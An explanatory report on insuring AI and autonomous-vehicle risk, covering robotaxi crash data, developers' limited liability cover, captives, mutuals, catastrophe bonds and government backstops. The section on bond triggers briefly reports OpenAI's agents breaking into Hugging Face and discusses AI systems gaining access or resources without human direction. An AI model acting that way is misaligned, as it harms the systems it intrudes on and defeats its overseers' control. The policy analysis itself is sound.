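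Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) explain in *Rise of the machines* how they made the two figures comparable. Until June 2025, companies had to report even trivial contact with a self-driving vehicle to the federal government, whereas people often don't report minor crashes. The researchers cut 1,692 federal records to 977 separate incidents, and then to 736 real crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. They read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, answering yes or maybe for 22 percent. These judgments are subjective, and the researchers say the method can't continue as fleets grow.

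The overall figure averages over large differences between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent below that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71 percent below in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent below in San Francisco, according to Carrier Management. In Austin it was 4 percent higher, though the sample there was small. An insurer that priced a San Francisco fleet by assuming a crash rate 68 percent below the local human rate would expect half as many crashes as Waymo had there.

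Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the study period, so Teoh and colleagues removed freeway crashes and miles from the human figures. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, and including them would have understated the human crash rate on the roads Waymo used. Because the study excluded freeways, it provides little evidence about freeway driving, which Waymo began offering to the public in late 2025. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) examines how far an insurer can rely on past mileage when a fleet moves to new conditions.

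Neither study provides much evidence about deaths. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would be expected to have fewer than one fatal crash over Waymo's 50 million miles. The federal records contained none, but that would often happen by chance even if Waymo were no safer than human drivers. Rare, severe crashes matter to insurers because one death or lifelong injury can cost them more than hundreds of minor repairs.

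The comparison group also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Britain's 2024 Act aims for a higher standard, the safety of "careful and competent human drivers" (*Explanatory Notes*, 2024), so a robotaxi could be safer than the average driver and still fall short.

Waymo is only one company, and it runs professionally maintained cars in cities it chose. Teoh and colleagues could not rate its competitors because they publish few or no mileage figures. An insurer should not charge another company the same premium as Waymo just because its cars also drive themselves.

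### Prices that depend on who is driving

Counting miles also lets an insurer charge different rates for human and automated driving. In January 2026 the American insurer Lemonade announced a policy for Tesla owners, starting in Arizona, that cuts the price per mile by about half when Tesla's Full Self-Driving software is steering. Suppose an owner pays 6 cents a mile for her own driving and 3 cents for the software's. If the car covers 1,000 miles in a month and the software drives 600 of them, she pays $42 instead of $60.

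Tesla's Full Self-Driving software needs a driver who watches the road and can take over, and that driver usually remains responsible for a crash. Lemonade is therefore insuring a supervised system, so the record of Waymo's driverless cars is weak evidence for its discount. Owners may also use the software mainly on easy roads. A lower crash rate per automated mile would then partly reflect the roads, and Lemonade would need to compare automated and manual driving on similar roads.

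Takeovers also make it harder to count crashes involving automation. If the driver grabs the wheel a second before the crash, a record of who was driving at impact will show a human-driven crash. Federal rules avoid this by requiring a report if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash.

### From personal policies to fleets

Robotaxi passengers don't need motor insurance for their trips, so operators will pay a larger share of premiums as robotaxis spread. The Department for Transport expects operators to buy policies for whole fleets, which may also have to cover mistakes by remote staff who help cars in difficulty. Companies responsible for the driving system will also need business insurance, and the department has asked whether product recall cover is a guide to its price.

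A privately owned car that drives itself only part of the time will need one policy that covers both the owner's driving and the software's. Fewer crashes should make that policy cheaper, but the price should fall by less than the number of crashes, because minor impacts can damage expensive sensors and leave a self-driving car unable to move.

Fleet insurance also concentrates risk. One faulty software update could affect 10,000 cars overnight, whereas that many human drivers would rarely make the same mistake in the same week. An insurer with access to a fleet operator's data might spot the fault after the first few crashes and press the operator to take the cars off the road.

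### Where general-purpose AI differs

Motor insurers can measure exposure to risk in miles driven, but insurers of chatbots have no comparable unit. A thousand answers about opening hours carry almost no risk, while one wrong answer about wiring an oven could cause a house fire. Insurers also usually lack a human baseline, because nobody has recorded how often shop assistants gave bad installation advice. A robotaxi works in a defined area under known conditions, whereas customers can ask a general-purpose model almost anything.

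A car can also record whether a person or the software was driving. If an employee edits a chatbot's draft and sends it to a client, there is no such record of what the employee and the chatbot each contributed.

Britain's pay-first rule might transfer to AI more easily than motor pricing. Under the 2018 Act, the manufacturer owes the insurer whatever it owed the victim, so a liability cap in the car's sales contract would not limit what the insurer recovers. By contrast, an insurer that takes over a deployer's rights against an AI vendor is normally bound by the cap in the vendor's contract. A rule like Britain's could help the insurer of a shop whose chatbot caused a flood. It would help much less with purely financial losses, because the model's developer often owes the victim nothing for those, leaving the insurer nothing to recover.

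## How frontier developers cover losses beyond their policies

When a frontier developer is legally liable for harm, its insurance may cover only a small part of the cost. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported, according to Carrier Management, that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Another person told the newspaper that the figure was significantly lower. All the newspaper's sources agreed that the cover fell far short of the multibillion-dollar claims OpenAI might have to pay.

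A year later, insurers that specialise in AI put the biggest developers' potential liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times. George Lewin-Smith of Testudo told the Journal that these companies are willing to buy billions of dollars of cover and can afford it, but that cover on this scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Nick Studer, who runs the insurance brokerage at Marsh, said there isn't enough capacity to cover all the risks the AI investment boom is creating, though he thinks this is changing. He presumably meant data centres as well as lawsuits. Both men earn money when companies buy more AI insurance.

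Anthropic, a buyer of insurance, gives much the same account in the registration statement it filed in October 2026. It warns that after a catastrophic AI incident "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity or expertise to cover the harm, as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The National Law Review quotes a further warning that Anthropic may be unable to insure some AI liabilities "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all", but doesn't report how much insurance Anthropic has. Companies list risks exhaustively in these filings, partly to protect themselves against shareholders' claims that they weren't warned, so the warnings are weaker evidence of a shortage than the low limits insurers offer.

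OpenAI has filed a draft registration statement too, but confidentially. SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO* dates the filing to 22 May 2026, while the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) puts it in June. OpenAI does not have to publish the document until 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors, and chief executive Sam Altman has ruled out a listing before 2027. Until the document is published, the disputed $300 million remains the best public figure for OpenAI's cover.

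A small policy can still be worth buying. According to the Hindustan Times, insurers sell policies to the major AI companies partly to reassure regulators and investors, because even a policy with a low limit shows that an outsider has examined the risk and accepted some of it. The developer still needs another way to pay for losses above the limit.

| Source of money | Who bears the loss | When they provide the money |
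|---|---|---|
| The developer's balance sheet | Its shareholders, then its creditors and victims | After the claim |
| Investor money set aside | Its shareholders | Before the claim |
| Captive without reinsurance | Its shareholders | Before the claim |
| Captive with reinsurance | Its shareholders, then reinsurers above an agreed sum | Reinsurers pay after the claim |
| Mutual | All the member developers | Partly before the claim, as premiums, and partly after it |
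| Catastrophe bond | Investors in the bond | Before the event |

### The company's own money

Anthropic could pay for most conceivable lawsuits itself, out of the roughly $132 billion it had in cash and short-term investments in June 2026. But according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, it has promised around $450 billion to cloud computing companies over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel. thezvi puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic presumably expects to pay most of this from future revenue, which a serious AI incident would probably reduce.

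Those commitments could also hurt victims if a developer went bankrupt. A developer with $50 billion left might owe $50 billion to people its model had harmed and $200 billion to suppliers. If all these debts ranked equally, each creditor would get 20 cents on the dollar, and the victims would receive $10 billion.

A developer could try to raise money after the loss by selling new shares. OpenAI's investors valued it at $1.25 trillion in November 2026, according to SmartAsset, so in normal times it could raise $50 billion by selling about 4 percent of the company. If a disaster cut that value by 80 percent, it would have to sell about 20 percent to raise the same amount. After a bad enough disaster, nobody might want to buy the shares.

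A developer that sets money aside in advance avoids having to raise it when that is hardest. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reports that OpenAI has considered doing this with some of the roughly $60 billion of investor funds it had in late 2025. Shareholders still bear the loss, because the money already belonged to their company. Victims gain only if the money is held where other creditors can't reach it, such as in a trust. Money in an ordinary account can go to other creditors, such as a cloud supplier, however the developer has labelled it.

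The liability caps in developers' contracts leave some losses with their customers, but they don't bind people outside those contracts, such as someone who loses power because of an AI-assisted attack. Anthropic acknowledges in its summary of risks that its "contractual protections and insurance may be insufficient", as quoted in International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

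### Why a captive alone transfers no risk

OpenAI has also discussed setting up a captive, an insurance company that it would own, according to *Stock market today*, a market report from Investing.com. A developer funds its captive with capital and premiums, and the captive pays the developer's claims.

For example, a developer with $5 billion might move $500 million of it into a captive and then face a $400 million claim. In the last row, the captive has paid a reinsurer $15 million to cover everything above $100 million. All figures are invented.

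| After the claim | Developer has | Captive has | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No captive | $4.6 billion | – | $4.6 billion |
| Captive without reinsurance | $4.5 billion | $100 million | $4.6 billion |
| Captive with reinsurance | $4.5 billion | $385 million | $4.885 billion |

Without reinsurance, the group has $4.6 billion left whether or not it owns a captive. Premiums don't change this, because they only move money from the parent to a company it owns. A victim with a $2 billion claim could collect $500 million from the captive and would have to pursue the parent for the rest. For this reason, a captive would not count as insurance under some proposals to make developers buy it.

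A captive's regulator normally requires it to keep enough capital for the policies it writes, so the parent can't quietly spend that money on chips. The captive also collects its own claims records and can buy directly from reinsurers, some of which don't sell to ordinary companies. Buying directly may get a developer better terms, but reinsurers have the same worries about AI as insurers do. If they won't cover the layer above $100 million, the developer is again in the position described in the second row of the table.

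### What a few developers could share

In a mutual, several developers would insure one another. For example, five developers might each have a 2 percent chance a year of a $1 billion loss, independent of the others, and agree to split every loss equally. The chance that at least one of them has a loss in a given year is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6 percent, so each member swaps a 2 percent chance of paying $1 billion for a 9.6 percent chance of paying $200 million or more. Each member's average cost stays at $20 million a year, but the standard deviation falls from $140 million to about $63 million.

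That benefit depends on the members' losses being independent. If the correlation between any two members' losses is 0.3, the formula for a pool of similar policies gives a standard deviation of about $93 million, so the mutual removes only a third of the spread. If one event hits all five members, it removes none. A ruling that training on copyrighted works is unlawful might hit all five, as might an attack that works on every leading model. Each member would then owe $1 billion to its own victims while the other four owed the same to theirs.

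Some members may also be unable to pay their share. A $50 billion loss split five ways is $10 billion each, which Anthropic could have paid from its cash in June but a developer with $5 billion could not. The other members would have to make up the difference, or victims would not be fully compensated. The richest member may see little point in joining, and a member that considers itself the most careful may not want to pay for the others' mistakes. One benefit is that members would have good reason to monitor how the others test and release models, though they could do so only if rival companies agreed to it.

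Large companies have built insurers of this kind before. When liability cover became scarce in the United States in the mid-1980s, 34 of them founded ACE (now Chubb) and 68 founded XL (now AXA XL) to insure very large claims. The founders came from many industries, so a single cause would rarely have led to claims against most of them in the same year. That is more likely with frontier developers, because they are few, build similar products and face similar lawsuits.

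### How a catastrophe bond works

Of these arrangements, only a captive with reinsurance brings in money from outside the AI industry. A catastrophe bond also does this, because most of its buyers are specialist funds and hedge funds that agree to lose their money if a defined disaster occurs. Insurers have used such bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes since the 1990s.

The organisation that wants protection, called the sponsor, sets up a separate company, called a special purpose vehicle. Investors buy, for example, $100 million of bonds from the vehicle, which keeps the money in safe assets such as short-term government debt. The sponsor pays the investors each year for taking the risk, and they also receive the interest on the safe assets. If the disaster occurs during the bond's term, often three years, the vehicle releases some or all of the $100 million to the sponsor. If it doesn't,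 the investors get their money back at the end of the term.

With a yearly risk payment of 8 percent, investors in this bond receive $8 million a year. If they believe the yearly chance of losing everything is 2 percent, their expected loss is $2 million and their expected gain is $6 million. If the true chance is 4 percent, they still gain $4 million on average. They break even at 8 percent and lose on average above that, assuming they receive the risk payment even in the year of the disaster.

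Investors might not notice such a mistake for a long time. If the true chance were 12 percent, they would lose $4 million a year on average, but there would still be a 68 percent chance of three years without a disaster.

The bond is expensive for the sponsor. If the true chance of a payout is 2 percent a year, the sponsor would pay about $400 million over 50 years to collect $100 million once, on average. A company might accept that to survive a bad year, but $100 million is less than 0.1 percent of what Anthropic had in cash and short-term investments in June. A bond large enough to matter to Anthropic would have to be worth many billions. The whole catastrophe bond market, including bonds that cover hurricanes, was worth only a little over $50 billion in 2025.

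### The cyber precedent

Cyber insurers have already persuaded investors to take on a risk with little history. In January 2023 Beazley sponsored the first cyber catastrophe bond, for $45 million, to protect itself if a single event cost it more than $300 million. In late 2023 Beazley, Axis, Chubb and Swiss Re sponsored four larger ones, which together raised $415 million. Hannover Re sponsored a bond of about $14 million whose payout depends on how long a cloud service is down.

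These bonds show that investors will accept losses from software if they have a model of the risk and a clear trigger for payment. But the bonds have had only a limited test. The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 does not appear to have caused a payout on any of them, so nobody yet knows how smoothly they would pay out after a disputed event.

Frontier AI risk would also be harder for investors to assess than cyber risk. The cyber sponsors were insurers and reinsurers, which mostly passed on the top layer of losses from thousands of policies. Investors could study the sponsor's past claims and a modelling firm's estimate of how often a very bad year would occur. A frontier developer would pass on its own liability, and investors would have few past claims and no established model of a catastrophic year to study.

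### A bond for AI disasters

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), a guest commentary, proposes that developers sponsor such bonds anyway. It assumes an expected loss of 2 percent of the bond's value a year and says investors would want four to six times that amount on top, because the risk is new and hard to model. The developer would therefore pay 10 to 14 percent of the bond's value each year. The 2 percent is the commentary's own estimate, and the commentary calls the true probability "highly uncertain".

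The commentary then assumes that five developers would each pay $10 million a year, or $50 million in total. That would support about $357 million of bonds at an annual rate of 14 percent, or $500 million at 10 percent. Each developer's share would be between $71 million and $100 million, at most a third of the cover that OpenAI reportedly already has. According to the commentary, this is a starting point, and the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years if regulators required developers to take part. Even $5 billion would be small compared with liabilities in the tens of billions.

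The commentary's proposal is also meant to make developers safer. Part of each developer's payment would depend on a "Catastrophic Risk Index", based on independent assessments of its safety practices. If the index lowered a developer's rate on $100 million of bonds all the way from 14 percent to 10 percent, the developer would save $4 million a year. Frontier developers already spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on safety research and compliance, according to the commentary, so that saving would probably change little at this scale. The audits and public disclosures that investors would demand before buying might matter more than the discount.

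Funds like catastrophe bonds because a hurricane in Florida hardly affects the rest of their portfolios. Investors also have reason to hesitate over AI risk because an AI disaster would probably bring down technology shares at the same time, as AI Frontiers acknowledges. A fund could bet against those shares to protect itself, but it would want a higher risk payment to cover the cost.

### Triggers and the gap between payment and loss

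A bond's contract has to define the event that releases the money. The trigger can be the sponsor's actual loss, which is accurate but slow to establish. With a parametric trigger, the vehicle pays a fixed sum as soon as measurements confirm a defined event, such as an earthquake above a certain magnitude near a certain city. The Geneva Association reports that some insurers are trying parametric triggers for AI failures because they make claims simpler to settle.

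The drawback is basis risk, the chance that the payment won't match the loss. For example, a hypothetical bond might pay a developer $100 million if its service is down for more than 24 hours, whatever the outage costs the developer.

| Event | Developer's loss | Bond pays | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-hour outage on a holiday weekend | $10 million | $100 million | +$90 million |
| 20-hour outage on the last day for filing taxes | $150 million | Nothing | −$150 million |
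| 30-hour outage that disrupts hospitals | $400 million | $100 million | −$300 million |
| Wrong tax advice for 18 months, with no outage | $2 billion | Nothing | −$2 billion |

The bond does worst in the last row, where the service runs normally but gives wrong answers. In the first row, the bond could reward a developer for prolonging an outage. A developer whose engineers expect to fix the service after 23 hours would collect $100 million if they took two hours longer. An outside monitor could time the outage but might never find out why it lasted so long.

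The payment also goes to the developer rather than to the people it harmed. If a court later found that the developer had not been careless, the developer could keep the $100 million and owe the hospital's patients nothing. A contract could require the vehicle to pay victims directly, but someone would then have to identify them and work out how much each had lost, which would make payment much slower.

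### What an outsider could measure

| Possible trigger | Who could verify it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A long outage | A monitoring company | The worst AI losses may involve no outage |
| A government order withdrawing a model | Anyone, from the public order | Officials may act before any harm, or not at all |
| Court awards above a set sum | The courts | Cases take years and often end in settlements |
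| AI losses across the industry above a set sum | An independent body that adds up insurers' claims | Insurers rarely record whether AI caused a claim |
| An AI agent gains access or resources it should not have | An evaluator with the developer's logs | The developer has to cooperate |

Outages are the easiest of these events to measure, and companies such as Parametrix already track them in cloud services. But they are also among the least likely to cause a loss that threatens a frontier developer.

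Court awards are closer to the losses developers fear, but a payout that required a judgment would not have covered Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors. Counting settlements would let a developer influence its own payout. If payouts depended on industry-wide losses, nobody would have to prove which developer caused each loss. But a developer could then collect because of a rival's mistake, and AI Frontiers points out that sharing costs this way weakens each developer's reason to be careful.

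AI Frontiers suggests the last trigger in the table, an AI system gaining access to resources beyond a threshold without human direction. This trigger is the closest to a catastrophe specific to AI and the hardest to connect to a sum of money. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, such a trigger might have released the whole $100 million, however small the damage. The evidence that the trigger had been met would also be in the developer's own records. Anthropic has promised to host outside evaluators, as thezvi notes, and they might be able to check those records. But they would be under heavy pressure if one finding in their report could move $100 million from investors to the company hosting them.

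The commentary proposes a compromise with two triggers. A technical event would put the money in escrow, and the vehicle would release it only after a court confirmed that the developer was liable. This would keep a developer from profiting from a harmless break-in. Investors would ask for a higher payment, because they could lose the use of their money for years while the case went through appeals.

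### What the price would reveal

If these bonds traded, their prices would give a rough public estimate of AI risk from people with money at stake. AI Frontiers says investors in existing catastrophe bonds have received risk payments of about two to five times the expected loss. If those are simple multiples, a payment of 8 percent could mean that investors believe the chance of disaster is anywhere from 1.6 to 4 percent. Investors would probably want a higher multiple for a new kind of risk, and nobody outside the fund would know how much higher.

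Comparisons between bonds would be more useful. If two developers had bonds with the same trigger and term, and investors wanted 8 percent from one and 12 percent from the other, they probably considered the second riskier. A jump in both rates after a new model came out would also be informative, unless the funds were just reacting to a fall in technology shares. But these comparisons need active trading, and a few hundred million dollars of bonds held by a handful of specialist funds may hardly trade at all.

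AI Frontiers argues that a failure to sell the bonds at plausible prices would signal a higher risk than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might also refuse to buy because they distrusted the trigger, couldn't check the developer's safety claims or already owned too many technology shares. An unsold bond would not by itself show that a catastrophe is likely.

Prices would be least informative about the worst outcomes. Investors in a $100 million bond lose the same amount whether the damage is $1 billion or $1 trillion, so the price can't be used to tell those two cases apart. Investors also have no reason to charge for a disaster that nobody survives. thezvi makes this point jokingly about Anthropic's ordinary shares and bonds, which he says will perform identically if its AI kills everyone.

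## Catastrophic losses and government backstops

Most disasters leave survivors with claims, and governments have sometimes promised to help pay them when private insurers would not cover the largest losses. Proposals for an AI backstop mostly borrow from American schemes for nuclear accidents and terrorism. Britain's terrorism scheme is a third model.

### Three sizes of loss

One large insurer, or a few sharing a policy, can pay for the smallest catastrophes. Kevin Kalinich of Aon thought insurers could absorb a loss of this size, $400 million or $500 million, from one company.

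*Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that losses in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity. It considers a catastrophe above roughly $50 billion almost uninsurable by conventional private markets.

These thresholds are well below the industry's total capital. Reinsurers worldwide held more than $700 billion in 2025, and American property and casualty insurers held over $1 trillion. Insured losses from natural catastrophes were $108 billion in the first half of 2025 and $47 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Aon figures in the newsletter Connected (2026). A $50 billion AI loss would therefore not bankrupt the industry. But the same capital backs policies on houses, cars and factories, and insurers will risk only a small part of it on a cause they can't price. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers a little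 over $40 billion, which was enough to make them restrict terrorism cover until governments stepped in, as Rosanes notes.

Losses from a severe pandemic could exceed insurers' capital. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts the direct, health-related losses from COVID-19 at over $10 trillion in the United States alone. A government couldn't fully compensate people for losses that large, but it could pay for part of them by taxing and borrowing over decades, which an insurer can't do.

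In the paper's worst case, an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage costs the American economy several trillion dollars over five years, partly because insurers withdraw cover and businesses stop adopting AI. This is a scenario, not a forecast. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*, some industry figures call the paper's warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products. In the paper's own account of the September 11 attacks, public fear caused most of the economic damage beyond the loss of lives and property. The loss of insurance added to the damage by delaying construction projects whose lenders required it.

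The third size of loss is an existential catastrophe, which may leave nobody to pay or to make a claim. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, points out that governments can't be held to account for such a loss any more than companies can.

### Why premiums leave out extinction

A premium reflects what the insurer expects to pay, which can be far less than the expected harm. Suppose an insurer with $5 billion available for claims covers a frontier AI developer without a policy limit. The table uses invented probabilities and assigns a value of $1 million to each of 8 billion lives, less than many governments use.

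| Event | Chance per year | Harm | Average harm per year | Average payment per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious failure | 1% | $1 billion | $10 million | $10 million |
| Catastrophe | 0.1% | $100 billion | $100 million | $5 million |
| Human extinction | 0.01% | $8,000 trillion | $800 billion | Nothing |

The insurer expects to pay $15 million a year, although the average harm is over $800 billion. It counts only $5 billion of the $100 billion catastrophe, because it would be bankrupt after that, and nothing for extinction. If the developer halved the chance of extinction, the average harm would fall by $400 billion a year, but the premium would not change.

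An insurer could try to include the risk of human extinction in its premiums, but it would never pay a claim for extinction, and a competitor could offer a lower premium by leaving that risk out.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* accepts that no institution can insure against extinction, but suggests that insuring related risks may help to control the risk of extinction. If better security made both a $1 billion break-in and a loss of control less likely, a premium discount for preventing the break-in would encourage security that reduced both risks. But the developer would get no discount for a precaution that helped only against extinction. Some scholars propose filling this gap with punitive damages for near misses.

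### How Price-Anderson pays for a nuclear accident

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because private insurers would not cover nuclear power on their own. Today the owner of a large nuclear plant must buy $500 million of liability insurance for the site. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all reactors in the scheme, roughly 95 in total, share the excess. For each reactor, an owner owes up to about $158 million, plus a possible 5 percent for legal costs, and pays at most about $25 million a year.

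The second layer is worth about $15 billion before legal costs. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* gives about $13 billion, a figure that seems to predate an inflation adjustment in 2023. The owners would take more than six years to pay in full at $25 million a year, so victims might have to wait unless the government advanced the money.

The two layers also cap liability. If a commercial reactor accident exceeds the cap, the law commits Congress to review the accident and take whatever action it decides is necessary to compensate the public. This is a vaguer promise than many summaries suggest when they describe the government as paying everything above the cap. After a $30 billion accident, the two layers would pay about $15.5 billion, and victims would depend on Congress for the other $14.5 billion.

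No claim has ever reached the second layer. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the worst at an American commercial reactor, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. So although the Act has helped to get reactors built, nobody knows how well it would work in a catastrophe.

### How the terrorism programme shares losses

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to commercial customers and commits the federal government to sharing the largest losses. Before the government pays anything, the treasury secretary must certify the event as terrorism, and insured losses across the industry must exceed $200 million in a year. Each insurer then pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums in the covered lines, and the government pays 80 percent of the insurer's losses above that amount.

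Suppose an attack costs $30 billion and falls on insurers that collected $40 billion of premiums in those lines the year before. If every insurer's losses exceed its own deductible, the sums are:

| Step | Insurers | Government |
|---|---|---|
| Deductible: 20% of $40 billion | $8 billion | – |
| Remaining $22 billion, split 20/80 | $4.4 billion | $17.6 billion |
| Total | $12.4 billion | $17.6 billion |

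The Treasury must then recover some or all of its payments through surcharges on commercial policies, including those of businesses that never bought terrorism cover. Recovery is compulsory for losses up to an industry threshold, recently about $50 billion, and the Treasury must collect 140 percent of the amount it is required to recover. In this example it would collect about $24.6 billion.

If insured losses reach $100 billion in a year, neither the government nor an insurer that has met its deductible owes anything for the excess. The 2019 renewal extended the programme to 31 December 2027.

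The current US terrorism insurance programme would pay for few AI disasters. According to CSIS, it can cover cyberattacks that the treasury secretary certifies as terrorism. But the law requires that someone acted to coerce the public or influence a government, so an accidental model failure wouldn't qualify. The programme also excludes most professional liability insurance, which is one of the most likely types to face claims over bad AI advice.

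A government backstop for AI risk could greatly affect insurers' exclusions. If it copied the duty to offer cover, an insurer would have to offer the customer a policy without an AI exclusion before it could attach one. The customer could still refuse that policy because of its price.

### How Pool Re builds a fund

Pool Re is a mutual that reinsures British insurers against terrorism. It began in 1993, after IRA bombings had driven reinsurers out of that market. Insurers keep the first part of each loss and pay Pool Re premiums to cover the rest. Pool Re has built up a fund of roughly £7 billion and also buys reinsurance. If both ran out, the British Treasury would lend it the money to pay claims, and Pool Re would repay the loan from future premiums.

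Pool Re pays the Treasury for this guarantee and has never used it. Since 2018, Pool Re has also covered physical damage from cyber terrorism, such as a fire that hackers start by taking over a factory's controls.

Pool Re collects much of its money before a disaster, whereas Price-Anderson's second layer is collected afterward. But Pool Re's fund took three decades to build. If frontier developers paid a combined $500 million a year into a similar fund, they would need 40 years to reach $20 billion, ignoring investment returns. An AI scheme would therefore probably have to rely at first on promises to pay after a disaster.

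### A $30 billion AI loss

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes similar layers for frontier AI. CSIS describes the paper's sketch as about $500 million of private cover, followed by an industry pool in the "low tens of billions". The paper calls the proportions illustrative. The $20 billion pool in this example is one value from CSIS's range, and neither source recommends it.

Suppose attackers use a flaw in a leading model to shut down several power companies, and the model's developer owes $30 billion. Private insurers would pay $0.5 billion, the pool $20 billion and the government $9.5 billion.

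| Total loss | Private insurers | Industry pool | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.3 billion | $0.3 billion | – | – |
| $5 billion | $0.5 billion | $4.5 billion | – |
| $30 billion | $0.5 billion | $20 billion | $9.5 billion |
| $100 billion | $0.5 billion | $20 billion | $79.5 billion |

The cost to taxpayers depends on the size of the pool. The government would pay $19.5 billion of the $30 billion loss with a $10 billion pool, and nothing with a $30 billion pool.

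If five developers split the $20 billion equally, each would owe $4 billion, about 25 times the $158 million maximum per reactor under Price-Anderson. With contributions of $158 million each, the pool would need 127 members to cover the loss. The developer that caused the loss might be bankrupt, which would leave the other four owing $5 billion each.

### Fees for a disaster nobody could pay for

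Under Trout's 2024 proposal, the government would cover AI developers' liability for disasters too large to insure, with no private insurer involved. In return, anyone training a model above a set amount of computation would have to join a government programme and pay a fee for each training run.

Because the fee would depend on the estimated harm, the government could charge for the risk of extinction even though it could never pay a claim for extinction. Trout accepts that this makes the fee a kind of tax on risk.

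The hard part is estimating the risk. Trout would survey experts, including the developers themselves, using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how others will answer. Experts earn more if their answer is more common than the group predicted. For example, if 40 percent of experts say that a disaster has more than a 1 percent chance, but the average prediction was that 25 percent would say so, they earn a bonus. In theory, people do best by answering honestly if they expect most others to be honest too.

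Developers would have a reason to understate the risk. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own estimate when setting its fee, making sure most respondents are independent, and fining collusion. A more basic problem is that honest experts can still be wrong. The method bases their pay on how their answers compare with other people's, and decades may pass without a disaster to test those answers against.

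The fees could also fail to reward safety. Trout criticises Price-Anderson because its indemnity fees depended on a reactor's maximum power, which gave owners no reason to run it more carefully. Yet he recommends basing the AI fee on computation, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If the fee depended on nothing else, a developer that tested a model thoroughly would pay as much as one that trained an equally large model and skipped the tests. The paper mentions individual fees but gives no formula for them.

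Trout would use some of the revenue to match developers' spending on safety research, giving more public money to projects that several developers support. Under the formula he recommends, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers each gave $1 million, the government would add $12 million, for a total of $16 million. If one developer gave $4 million alone, the government would add nothing.

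### Layered and staged plans

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes two layers of coverage above private insurance. Frontier developers would have to buy liability insurance, an industry pool would cover recurring losses short of catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure rare, extreme losses. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, by contrast, the pool pays for catastrophes.

Unless a pool for recurring losses charged each member according to its record, careful developers would regularly pay for careless ones, which would weaken the incentive to be careful. Charging by record would be easier than in a catastrophe pool, because it would soon be clear from frequent losses which members were careless. But if the pool didn't cover catastrophes, the government would have to start paying sooner.

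CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop but delay it until better data exists. Its plan starts with an incident database and a national map of the losses that insurers exclude. CSIS proposes a backstop modelled on the terrorism programme in an early summary in its paper, but in its detailed recommendation it prefers Price-Anderson, under which private insurers and the industry pay first.

CSIS is too optimistic in arguing that the backstop would never pay out, and so would cost nothing, if private insurers end up covering AI well. Developers might take more risks, and insurers might charge them less, as soon as they could count on federal money.

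An annual exercise run by the terrorism programme could help with the missing data. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) describes how the Treasury invents an attack each year and requires most insurers in the market to estimate their losses from it. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. One earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, produced estimated losses of more than $240 billion.

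Carpenter and colleagues propose the same exercise for AI. The terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run, so an AI version would waste little money if its estimates were poor. Insurers would also have to find out which customers depend on the AI model in the scenario. The exercise could estimate how much such a disaster would cost, but not how likely it is.

### No American backstop yet

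The US government does not appear to have proposed an AI insurance backstop as of December 2026. CSIS says the government has not taken a position on whether AI insurance capacity should grow or shrink. Some industry officials have called for a government backstop, according to the Hindustan Times.

The bills described in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) aim to prevent disasters rather than pay for them. The Frontier Act, from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require audits and let the commerce secretary suspend AI development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Another bill would require developers of advanced AI to be able to shut their systems down.

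In October a House Democrat released a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Such a law would increase the liabilities that a government backstop might one day have to cover.

### Subsidy and moral hazard

If a $30 billion loss has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the government's $9.5 billion share costs taxpayers $95 million a year on average. If developers pay nothing for this protection, it is a subsidy and gives them less reason to avoid the loss. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls the terrorism programme "a straight subsidy" and says there is evidence that it has caused moral hazard. The later surcharges don't solve this, because careful and careless policyholders pay them alike.

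Supporters reply that the government already provides this protection for free. After a large enough disaster, it would probably help the victims and might rescue the developer. Trout calls the carelessness that comes from expecting such help "charity hazard". A formal scheme could at least charge for the help in advance. If a careful developer had a 0.5 percent chance of causing the loss and a careless one had a 2 percent chance, their fees would be $47.5 million and $190 million a year. That difference would give developers a real incentive to be careful, provided that someone could tell the two apart.

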